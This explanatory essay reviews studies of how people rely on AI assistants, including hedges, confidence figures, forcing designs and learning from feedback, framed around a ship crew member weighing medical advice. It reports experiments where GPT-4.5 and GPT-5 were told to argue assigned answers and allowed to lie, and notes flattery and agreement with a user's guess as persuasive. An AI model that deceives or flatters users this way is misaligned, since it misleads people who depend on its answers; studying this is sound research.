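An assistant can also express doubt in ordinary language. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and four co-authors asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For some of these participants, the researchers added a hedge to the start of certain answers.

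| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 19% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 75% | 73% | 27% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 78% | 68% | 23% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 93% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge's effects were in the same direction, but small enough to be due to chance. A further analysis suggested that the first-person hedge helped by reducing overreliance, though people still accepted many wrong answers.

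Participants whose assistant hedged did about as well as those who had no AI and looked things up themselves. Part of the benefit may have come from hedges leading people to search the web. In the group with first-person hedges, participants searched for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, and some said afterwards that the assistant's doubt had prompted them. The crew member cannot search the web. A hedge can still help her decide whether to divert, but it cannot lead her to a better diagnosis.

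Showing uncertainty in more detail may even discourage checking. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, although the questions may have been too hard for any display to help much.

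A step-by-step display could have this effect because it looks as if somebody has already checked the answer, even though the model that wrote it also produced the scores.

### After a confident mistake

Users who catch the assistant being confidently wrong may stop believing its confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. They learned the truth after every bet. One group saw reasonable confidence figures throughout. Another group did too, except on questions 11 to 15, where the AI gave wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence.

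The group that saw the confident mistakes bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group that did not, and afterwards earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five right answers given with low confidence lowered people's bets less. When the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes, one had no clear effect on bets, but three lowered them.

The paper describes the recovery of trust as very slow in its abstract, but states in its introduction that trust did not recover. Its results suggest that people's judgement recovered but their willingness to bet did not. After five confident mistakes, participants judged 86% of answers correctly up to the 40th question and 90% after it, close to the 92% achieved by people who saw no such mistakes. Their bets stayed at about 5.4 cents, while the others bet 6.6 to 6.8 cents. Some of that caution was sensible, since an assistant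 that has been confidently wrong five times in a row might make the same kind of mistake again.

The game also shows that people can learn to interpret confidence figures that are not calibrated. In the normal rounds, the AI's right answers had confidence figures between 45% and 85% and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so any answer above 55% was right. Betting that every answer above 45% was right would have won about 91% of the time, and participants who saw no confident mistakes did about that well. But they saw the correct answer after every question, and the crew member may not get that feedback.

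### Hiding the doubtful parts

A developer could also remove doubtful statements before the user sees them. Do and Geyer (*Hide or Highlight*, 2025) tested this on 148 of their colleagues at IBM, who read AI-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original text were wrong. Some participants saw the original text unmarked, some saw it with either the doubtful or the sound parts highlighted, and others saw it with the doubtful parts cut or made vague, so that "Paris in 1950" might become "another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could check the person's Wikipedia page.

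| | Correct judgements | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Sound parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts cut out | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Cutting or blurring the doubtful parts of the text raised trust and led to more correct judgements than highlighting them, though the advantage over unmarked text was small enough that it could be due to chance. However, human fact-checkers had labelled each fact, so the "doubtful" parts were exactly the false ones. A real system has to estimate which parts are false, so it would sometimes cut true statements and leave false ones in. Do and Geyer say their findings do not apply to high-stakes decisions where people need to oversee the system.

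The crew member's case shows why. If the assistant puts the chance of appendicitis at 15%, a filter that removes unlikely claims would delete "he may have appendicitis". But a 15% chance that the man needs a surgeon is well above her limit of one in eleven, so that is the one sentence that should make her divert. A filter for medical advice would have to weigh how much harm each possibility could do as well as how likely it is.

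### Do people misread hedges?

Critics object that people ignore hedges or misread them. The experiments give little support to the first objection but plenty to the second. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people would rely on it.

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
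| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Each experiment had only 25 participants, so one person changing their mind would move a figure by 4 points. Even so, the figures for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which mean nearly the same thing, differ by 32 points. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" made almost everyone reject the answer. This is too strong a reaction if the assistant is right 60% of the time when it uses that phrase and the user would otherwise have to guess between two options.

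Percentages avoid some of this confusion but create some of their own. Fregosi and colleagues used words in their experiment partly because studies differ on whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence. In its guidance for designers, Microsoft recommends phrases such as "I am 60% confident that..." but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users. Developers may also be reluctant to use hedges. In the study by Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, even though they answered more questions correctly with it.

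The crew would be less likely to misread the assistant's confidence figures if the shipping company told them in advance what to do with each one. A card beside the screen could say "Stay on course only if the assistant gives 95% or more", so the crew member would not have to decide what 95% means. The company would first have to test the rule on 32 answers given at 95% or above, and all 32 would have to be right. If the assistant is that confident in only half of the cases where it recommends the antibiotic, testers will need about 64 such recommendations to collect the 32 answers.

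Even a tested confidence figure describes only patients with similar descriptions. If the crew member doesn't mention that the man's belly has gone rigid, the assistant may say it is 97% sure of its answer and be right for 97% of patients with descriptions like his, although almost anyone with a rigid belly needs a surgeon. Asking about the belly before giving a figure might prevent this error, but better calibration would not.

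## The case for limiting what the assistant may decide

Railway signalling equipment stops a signaller from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track, however sure he is that the line is clear, so nobody has to judge whether he is right. A shipping company could limit an AI assistant in a similar way by deciding in advance which actions a crew may take based only on the assistant's answers. The limit would apply whatever the answer was and however confident it sounded.

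The case for limiting what the assistant may decide is most convincing where a mistake is irreversible and nobody can notice it in time. Suppose the assistant recommends the antibiotic, the ship passes the last harbour within reach, and the man's appendix bursts that night. The crew member could not have learned from a test score or a confidence figure that the advice was wrong this time. On this view, the company should ensure that his life does not depend on her judging the answer correctly.

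### Operators who are out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people responsible for work they no longer know how to do. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and expect operators to take over when the machinery fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use. Experienced operators can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting in a few moves, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, experienced operators may perform like inexperienced ones. They usually also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than normal.

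Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge described a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Calling a supervisor may not help, since he may also be out of practice. Ibrahim and colleagues see a similar risk for doctors who rely on language models for diagnosis, and warn that people who lose a skill may also get worse at judging when to trust the machine.

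The argument about losing skill fits a ship's doctor better than the crew member, who has no diagnostic skill to lose. But another of Bainbridge's points applies directly to the crew member. Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". At best, the operator can judge whether a decision seems acceptable. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which language models often do not do.

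Bainbridge's remedies depended on how easily the process could be shut down. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or a machine has to keep it stable. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to react, and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant. The ship's nearest equivalent to shutting down is diverting, which is possible only while a harbour is within reach.

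### Relying on a machine without trusting it

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, gives the example of a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine every Monday. It would be odd to say he trusts her to leave, the way a patient trusts a doctor who has cared for him for 15 years. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, points out that a broken lift disappoints us but does not betray us, as a friend does by giving away a secret.

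An AI has no goodwill towards its users, and blaming it for a fatal misdiagnosis would make little sense. Hatherley and Ryan therefore conclude that an AI is not something we can trust. By their standard, Lee and See's definition of trust as an expectation describes only a form of reliance.

Other philosophers disagree. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, notes that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's old one, and counts it against a theory of trust if the theory implies that these people are mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes a derived sense of trust, in which trusting an AI means trusting the people who designed or tested it.

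This dispute does not affect whether the crew member should divert. Suppose a doctor and an assistant would each be wrong in 20% of the cases where they recommend the antibiotic. The crew member can trust the doctor in the full sense, and blame him if he was careless. But she should divert whichever of them advised her, because the man has the same 20% chance of needing a surgeon.

The philosophers' statements support this reading. Hatherley accepts that doctors would have to defer to an AI that surpassed them at key clinical tasks, and Ryan says that being unable to trust AI does not mean we should distrust it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that knowing a system's reliability is enough to decide how far to rely on it. They limit this claim to systems trained on data with known right answers, which excludes general chatbots. Tests on hospital cases could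 establish a chatbot's reliability at diagnosis, but not on every question a crew might ask.

The argument does bear on who is responsible for the outcome. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy lets the companies that build and use it escape responsibility. Holding them responsible can also make people safer, because a company that has to answer for a bad diagnosis has a reason to test its assistant properly. Making the crew member sign for the decision would leave her to blame for a diagnosis she could not judge, without making the patient any safer.

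### Rules for irreversible actions

One possible rule is to take the reversible step first, which here means turning towards a harbour, because a ship that sails on may not be able to return in time. In the earlier example, the assistant recommends the antibiotic for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, so always diverting means 80 unnecessary diversions. Under this rule, the ship always turns towards the harbour but resumes its course if the patient clearly improves within 12 hours. If 40 of the 80 improve that quickly, and turning back then costs a quarter as much as a full diversion, the rule saves the cost of 30 full diversions.

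However, some patients may seem better only because their appendix has burst. If each missed surgical case again counts as ten unnecessary diversions, turning back for three such patients would cancel the saving. Unlike the first turn, the decision to turn back requires medical judgement. The company could have a doctor set the conditions for turning back in advance, or require the ship to continue to the harbour once it has turned.

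Another rule requires a second person to agree before anyone does something irreversible. Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile. Suppose each of two people on the ship would object to 40% of the assistant's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. With the same 100 patients, one person would approve 72 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones, an error rate of 14%. If both must approve and they judge independently, about 65 right recommendations and 7 wrong ones pass, which lowers the error rate to 10%. That is still slightly above the crew member's limit of one in eleven.

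In practice, the second person would probably help less than this, because both would read the same persuasive reply. They would help more if they examined the patient before reading the reply. Their approval may also become a formality. Bainbridge mentions that plants often make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A company could also let the assistant retrieve approved procedures but not compose new ones. Doctors on shore would write the instructions, and the assistant would find the relevant page and display it unchanged, so it could not invent a dose. But choosing the page may amount to making the diagnosis, so the assistant could still show accurate instructions for the wrong illness.

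Written procedures cannot cover every case either. Bainbridge noted that operators have to fill in the gaps, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then expect them to supply the intelligence. An unusual illness could leave the crew member without a procedure when she most needs one. The rule therefore has to include what she should do when no procedure applies, such as diverting, or calling a doctor if the link is working.

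### Making people think first

Another rule requires users to record their own answer before they see the assistant's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace. The researchers analysed results from 199 people, who each used two of the designs.

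In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In the "forcing" designs, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
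| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with the forcing designs chose the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion at once, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall score hardly changed. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so copying the AI every time would have scored 75%. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people answered about 67% of the questions correctly with the forcing designs and about 72% with the ordinary ones. The forcing designs seem to have made people reject some good suggestions along with the bad.

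Users also liked the forcing designs slightly less. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 on average and the ordinary designs 3.78. That gap could be due to chance, but among people who enjoy mental effort it was wider (3.44 against 3.75) and unlikely to be chance. Users found the forcing designs more complex, too. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that let its crews choose a design might end up with a less protective one.

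The three forcing rules did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking. Such rules may also fail on harder decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing rules failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

Answering first also helps only if the user knows something about the question. People can often tell which food on a plate is high in carbohydrates, but the crew member may be guessing. Suppose she is right half the time, whether or not the patient needs a surgeon. Of 100 patients for whom the assistant recommends the antibiotic, 80 need only that and 20 need a surgeon. She will have written "antibiotic" for 40 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. The assistant is wrong 20% of the time whether or not they agree, so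 her answer adds no information.

If she were right 75% of the time, and her mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's, they would agree on the antibiotic in 65 cases and both be wrong in 5 of those. When they agreed, the chance of error would be about 8%, low enough to stay on course. An answer-first rule could therefore help a trained medic much more than an untrained crew member.

Recording an answer also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

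### When the only alternative is a guess

The main objection to all such limits is that refusing a fairly reliable answer can also lead to deaths. Suppose no harbour is within reach and the crew member must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save the patient. The assistant picks the right one 80% of the time, and she picks it 50% of the time on her own. If 100 crews face this choice, about 80 patients survive if the crews follow the assistant and about 50 survive if a rule forbids them to.

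If the crews' guesses are unrelated to the assistant's mistakes, the rule saves 10 patients whom the assistant would have got wrong, but 40 die whom it would have got right. A company might still prefer the rule to protect itself, even though 30 more patients would die. Investigators could trace the assistant's 20 fatal mistakes to a product the company had installed, while the 50 deaths under the rule might look like ordinary misfortune at sea.

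The result is different when a harbour is within reach. If we weigh the harms as before, following the assistant's advice to stay on course for 100 patients does as much harm as 200 unnecessary diversions, while diverting every time does as much as 80. The crew member's coin-toss guesses would do as much as 140, and they would beat the assistant's advice only because they would send the ship to a surgeon half the time. A rule against staying on course on the assistant's word alone is a good one here, because there is a safer option that does not depend on the crew member's diagnosis. The rule should no longer apply once the last harbour is out of range, because it would leave her with nothing better than a guess.

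Skill loss is a reason to limit reliance on the assistant even when it is better than the user, but it rarely justifies banning that reliance. Suppose a medic who practises diagnosis is right 70% of the time, but her unaided accuracy would fall to 50% if she always followed the assistant. The assistant is right 80% of the time when it works, and she has to manage alone when it doesn't. She would get more answers right by following it as long as it worked more than two-thirds of the time.

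A company can also preserve an operator's skill without a ban. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

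## Can users learn how reliable an assistant is?

A rule that sends the ship to harbour protects the sick man regardless of what the crew member thinks of the assistant. With test scores, checks and confidence figures, she still makes the decision, so they protect him only if she trusts the assistant about as much as it deserves. She may have read that it is right 80% of the time, but she has also watched it give forty sensible answers about the fuel pump, and those may influence her more.

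In psychologists' tests, people seem to learn from experience how reliable an adviser is when someone tells them the right answer after each question. Without that feedback they learn much less, and sometimes nothing.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave American students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe on the pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water. (It falls.) Participants got 49% of the questions right, about what they would get by guessing.

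Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

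Participants saw the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment and never saw it in the second. Both ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. In the third experiment, participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. It ended with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser's last answer was always wrong. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's last answer.

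| | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and right (106 people) | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and right (97 people) | 38% | n/a | 48% |

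With feedback, people relied far more on an adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Four wrong answers in a row did not reduce their reliance on the adviser when they got no feedback. The differences between 38% and 48% and between 95% and 80% are both small enough to be due to chance, although participants' confidence did shift further towards the adviser with the perfect record.

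The rest of the third experiment's 420 participants saw only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer, which persuaded far fewer people than a conversation did (17% against 42%). With feedback, 25% followed the final hint if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. A good record therefore made people more likely to follow a bare hint too, and this effect was not clearly smaller than it was for conversations. This suggests that people were learning how often the adviser's answer was right, which requires no rapport with it.

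### Distrust that gives way when users are unsure

Even with feedback, people trusted the always-wrong adviser too much. In the first experiment, when this adviser disagreed with participants, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation, 35% in the fourth and 61% in the fifth. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance, because they were so unsure of it.

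The most likely reason for the rebound is that participants were sure of their first four answers, so they could resist the bad adviser, but were unsure of the last and followed its advice. This is discouraging for the crew member, who asks the assistant because she has no answer of her own.

The same participants knew that the adviser was poor. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. They could easily have used this knowledge, because each question had two possible answers and the adviser was always wrong, so the sensible choice was always the answer it didn't give. The result fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance well, since feedback had lowered people's trust but most of them still relied on the adviser.

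Without feedback, people sometimes resisted a false argument but did not become warier of the adviser. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they came to accept 81% of the true answers the adviser argued for but only 48% of the false ones. Yet those who had heard four false arguments were just as easy to persuade at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

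Even this ability to resist false arguments depended on people's confidence in their own view. Across the combined experiments, true answers were an estimated 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones to people who were 90% confident, but only 1 point more persuasive to people who were 50% confident. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

### Trust that starts high

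In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, people never found out whether the adviser was right, yet they accepted almost as many of its final answers as people in the first experiment who had seen it get four out of four right. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved itself, but they concluded that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

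A fourth experiment tested this with American adults recruited online (average age 37). They discussed the questions either with GPT-5 or with another participant, and all received feedback. When GPT-5 disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer, even though people were typically about 89% confident in their own. After GPT-5 had given four confirmed right answers, 90% did, an increase that could be due to chance. After it had given two right answers and two wrong ones, only 55% did.

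"Lost rather than gained" is a little too strong, because GPT-5 mostly argued for true answers in the first conversations of that comparison but for false ones half the time in the final conversation. In an unplanned analysis of conversations with an equal mix of true and false answers, acceptance rose from 74% with no record to 90% with a perfect one. The increase was less certain when the researchers calculated the starting level differently.

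The third experiment also suggests that trust can grow. When the assistant had a perfect record, 67% of people gave up a correct answer if feedback had confirmed that record, compared with 38% if it had not. A good record can add little trust when people accept nearly everything from the start, so it can have more effect when they are sure enough of their own answer to resist at first.

Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A good record hardly helped the humans, who persuaded 51% of people on the final question after four right answers and 45% after two. But these advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of physics. They had to defend an assigned answer, which was the opposite of their own on 48% of questions. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false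 statements in 35% of conversations, against 5% for GPT-5. Listeners might reasonably give little credit to someone who was right for a bad reason, and the comparison does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor.

### When a good record misleads

People who had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable were easier to mislead when it was wrong. In the first experiment, the adviser's false last answer persuaded 96% of participants when its record had been perfect until then, compared with 71% when it had been right half the time.

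It would be unfair to call these people gullible. If every level of reliability seems equally likely at the start, four right answers out of four give an estimate of 5/6, or 83%. Participants' own confidence was much weaker evidence. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If someone whose answer is 55% likely to be right disagrees with an adviser that is 83% likely to be right, and only one of them can be right, the adviser is right about 80% of the time:

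(0.83 × 0.45) / (0.83 × 0.45 + 0.17 × 0.55) ≈ 0.80

Participants were more likely to be right if they sided with the adviser. This failed in the third experiment because the researchers had picked a question that the participant had answered correctly, which the participant had no way of knowing.

Feedback had taught these people how reliable the adviser was on average, but not which of its answers were wrong. The same would happen to a crew member who practised on a hundred cases with an answer key and saw the assistant get 95 right. She would have good reason to stay on course when it recommended the antibiotic, but she would also follow it in nearly all the cases where it was wrong. More practice of this kind would not help her recognise those cases.

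### How far these results reach

Most assistants, unlike the models in these experiments, are not trying to persuade users of a particular answer, so they may argue for a mistake less forcefully or withdraw it when the user objects. The models in the experiments conceded in only 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, and GPT-5 never did. An assistant that is wrong every time is also an extreme case, although its unreliability should be easier to notice than in everyday use.

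The students took part for course credit and weren't paid for right answers. Their conversations averaged 1.2 minutes in the first experiment. Someone with a sick colleague would probably read more carefully, though she would also be more tired and frightened. Five short conversations in one sitting may be weak evidence of what people learn over months of use.

The result about learning without feedback also comes only from students talking to GPT-4.5, because everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback. That feedback was better than most people get, since it came immediately and from a source participants had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues did not test delayed or partial feedback, which is the kind a ship's crew is most likely to receive.

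### How people judge advisers without feedback

In earlier experiments, people could learn who gives good advice even when nobody told them the right answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, reported that advisers quickly acquire a reputation and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. As Jones and colleagues describe the task, people guessed the years of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Anyone who knows roughly when the United States began can tell that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is unreliable. A very wide range is a sign that the adviser doesn't know, while a guess of 1778 may fit what the listener half remembers.

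Errors are much harder to spot when the assistant chooses between two answers. The wrong answer to the canoe question looks as sensible as the right one, and a fluent explanation can make it look even better. "Start the antibiotic" and "divert" are both plausible too, so a wrong recommendation would probably not look absurd to the crew member.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people could learn how reliable advisers were even from advice on two-option questions. They showed 46 people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which held more. Participants then heard from one of four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half of the participants received feedback. Those who did not were still more influenced by the accurate advisers, although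 their ratings of the advisers' competence did not differ clearly by accuracy.

People can do this by noticing how often an adviser agrees with them. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

| How often the person is right | Agreement with the 80% adviser | Agreement with the 60% adviser | Gap |
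|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |

The researchers adjusted the dots so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the advisers' rates of agreement with a participant differ by 8 points. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also give more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure of. If those answers are right 90% of the time, the gap doubles. Participants needed many meetings to tell the advisers apart, and they met each one about 100 times. Someone who counted only agreements would need about 300 answers from each adviser to clearly distinguish an 8-point gap from chance.

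A person who is only guessing can't tell good advisers from bad ones by how often they agree with her, because both will agree equally often, however many conversations she has. Pescetelli and Yeung found something similar in a computer simulation, where simulated people who were poor at the task were also poor at telling which of the others were good at it.

This explains much of the difference from the experiments with GPT-4.5. Participants in those experiments were right about half the time, and their confidence was a poor guide to when they were right. The researchers also arranged for the adviser to agree with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, whether its record was good or bad. Participants therefore couldn't learn anything about the adviser from agreement or confidence, and four conversations would have been too few anyway. Users who know something about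 a subject and ask about it often may learn more than those students did, but the crew member will not if her guesses about diagnosis are right half the time.

### Trusting the adviser who agrees

Judging an adviser by agreement misleads users when the adviser tends to make the same mistakes they do. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement, so that some advisers agreed with participants often but were right only 60% of the time. Participants without feedback rated the agreeable advisers as more competent, and accuracy made no clear difference to their ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on how much the advice influenced them, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered more, though participants still favoured the advisers who agreed with them. *Psychology of advisor choice* reports a partial replication of the finding that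 agreeable advisers have more influence when there is no feedback.

In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate, but one agreed with participants more often when they felt sure and less often when they felt unsure. Participants without feedback tended to give this adviser the most weight, while those with feedback tended to give it the least. Some of the differences were small. Still, someone who wants help would be better served by the opposite preference, because an adviser adds most when the person asking doesn't already know the answer.

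An assistant can easily become this kind of adviser. If the crew member types "I think he's pulled a muscle, should I be worried?", an overly agreeable model may lean towards a pulled muscle because she mentioned it. She would then take the agreement as evidence that the assistant is good at diagnosis, when it had only repeated her guess. She could avoid this by asking without mentioning her theory. Flattery may also help to persuade people. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, it was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion, although that analysis cannot show that flattery caused people to change their minds.

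### Beliefs that do not move

If people ignore feedback, it cannot correct their trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten questions of each kind. For each question, people saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then used a slider to estimate how likely the AI was to be right in future.

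People didn't move the slider after 67% of the answers. On average, they moved it about half as far as a Bayesian calculation would recommend. That average combines many occasions when they didn't move it with fewer occasions when they moved it about as far as they should. The second group looks better than a random selection of occasions would, because the researchers included only those when the slider moved. People were more likely to move it after a surprising result, such as a mistake by an AI they thought was excellent.

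A person may learn from an answer and still leave the slider where it was, because the right adjustment is often small. Suppose someone believes the AI is 70% reliable, as firmly as if she had already seen it get seven of ten answers right. One more right answer should raise her estimate to 8/11, or 73%, and a wrong one should lower it to 7/11, or 64%. If she thinks in round numbers, she might reasonably leave the slider at 70% after the right answer.

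Small adjustments added up over ten questions, though. People who moved the slider at least once began about 31 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy on average, and were still about 21 points away after ten rounds of feedback. People who never moved it began and finished about 30 points away, although they had received much the same feedback.

Biswas and colleagues also distinguish both of these problems from a third, in which people change what they say about the AI but keep relying on it as before. Their analysis does not measure how often this happens. The students who rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 and then followed it look like an example. A running total, such as "right in 14 of the last 20 cases", might help someone who ignores single results, but someone who already knows that the assistant is poor needs a clear instruction about what to do instead, or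 a better alternative.

### Training people on an aid's mistakes

An employer can let people see an aid fail before a failure would do harm. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They warned both groups of trainees that the aid could be wrong, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

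People who had experienced the failures checked more of the system's readings afterwards before accepting a diagnosis, but they still did not check everything they needed to. The participants who later followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who checked little. With only 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that such training changes how people check than that it prevents accidents.

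The training also worked by getting people to use evidence they already had. Operators could use the simulator's readings to confirm or refute each diagnosis, so being more suspicious made them safer. The crew member can take a temperature and feel the man's belly, and training on the assistant's past mistakes might teach her to do both before reading its reply, but it would not teach her to tell appendicitis from a kidney stone. If she becomes more suspicious but has nothing more to check, she will reject more answers, including right ones.

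Too many failures in training could therefore do harm. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 5% of the cases where it recommends the antibiotic, but trainers make it wrong in 25% of practice cases so that every trainee sees some mistakes. If a missed surgical case is again ten times as bad as an unnecessary diversion, a trainee who expects the practice error rate at sea will divert every time. For every 100 antibiotic recommendations, she will make 95 unnecessary diversions, which do almost twice as much harm as the five missed cases would have done (95 against 50). Trainers who add failures should also tell trainees the real error rate.

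### How much feedback is enough?

None of these studies shows how much feedback a user needs. Four answers are clearly too few to tell a good assistant from an excellent one. An assistant that is right 80% of the time gets all four right 41% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time does so 81% of the time. At sea, a crew might need many years to collect enough cases.

The feedback that crews do get may also mislead them. Suppose the assistant recommends the antibiotic for 100 patients across a fleet and is wrong about 20 of them. If the crews never learn about 12 of these mistakes, perhaps because the patients leave the ship at the next port and nobody writes back, the crews will count 92 successes and estimate the error rate at 8%, which is below the limit for staying on course. The actual error rate is 20%.

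An experiment could show how much feedback users need to learn how reliable an assistant is in a particular job. The participants should have about as much medical training as the crew member, and the cases should come from hospital records that show what was wrong. The assistant should make its own mistakes rather than be told to argue for a chosen answer. Researchers could select cases so that its recommendation of the antibiotic was right 95% of the time for some participants and 80% for others.

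Participants would practise on 10, 40 or 160 cases, and learn the correct diagnosis after none of them, a tenth, half or all. Another group would learn it only after choosing to divert, as a crew might from a surgeon ashore. A further group would have no practice and would read the assistant's test score instead, because experiments that Jones and colleagues cite found that people rely more on systems described as more accurate. Everyone would then decide whether to stay on course or divert in 20 new cases without feedback, and would lose ten times as much money for missing a surgical case as for diverting unnecessarily. Some should return a month later for another 20 cases, to test whether they retain what they learned.

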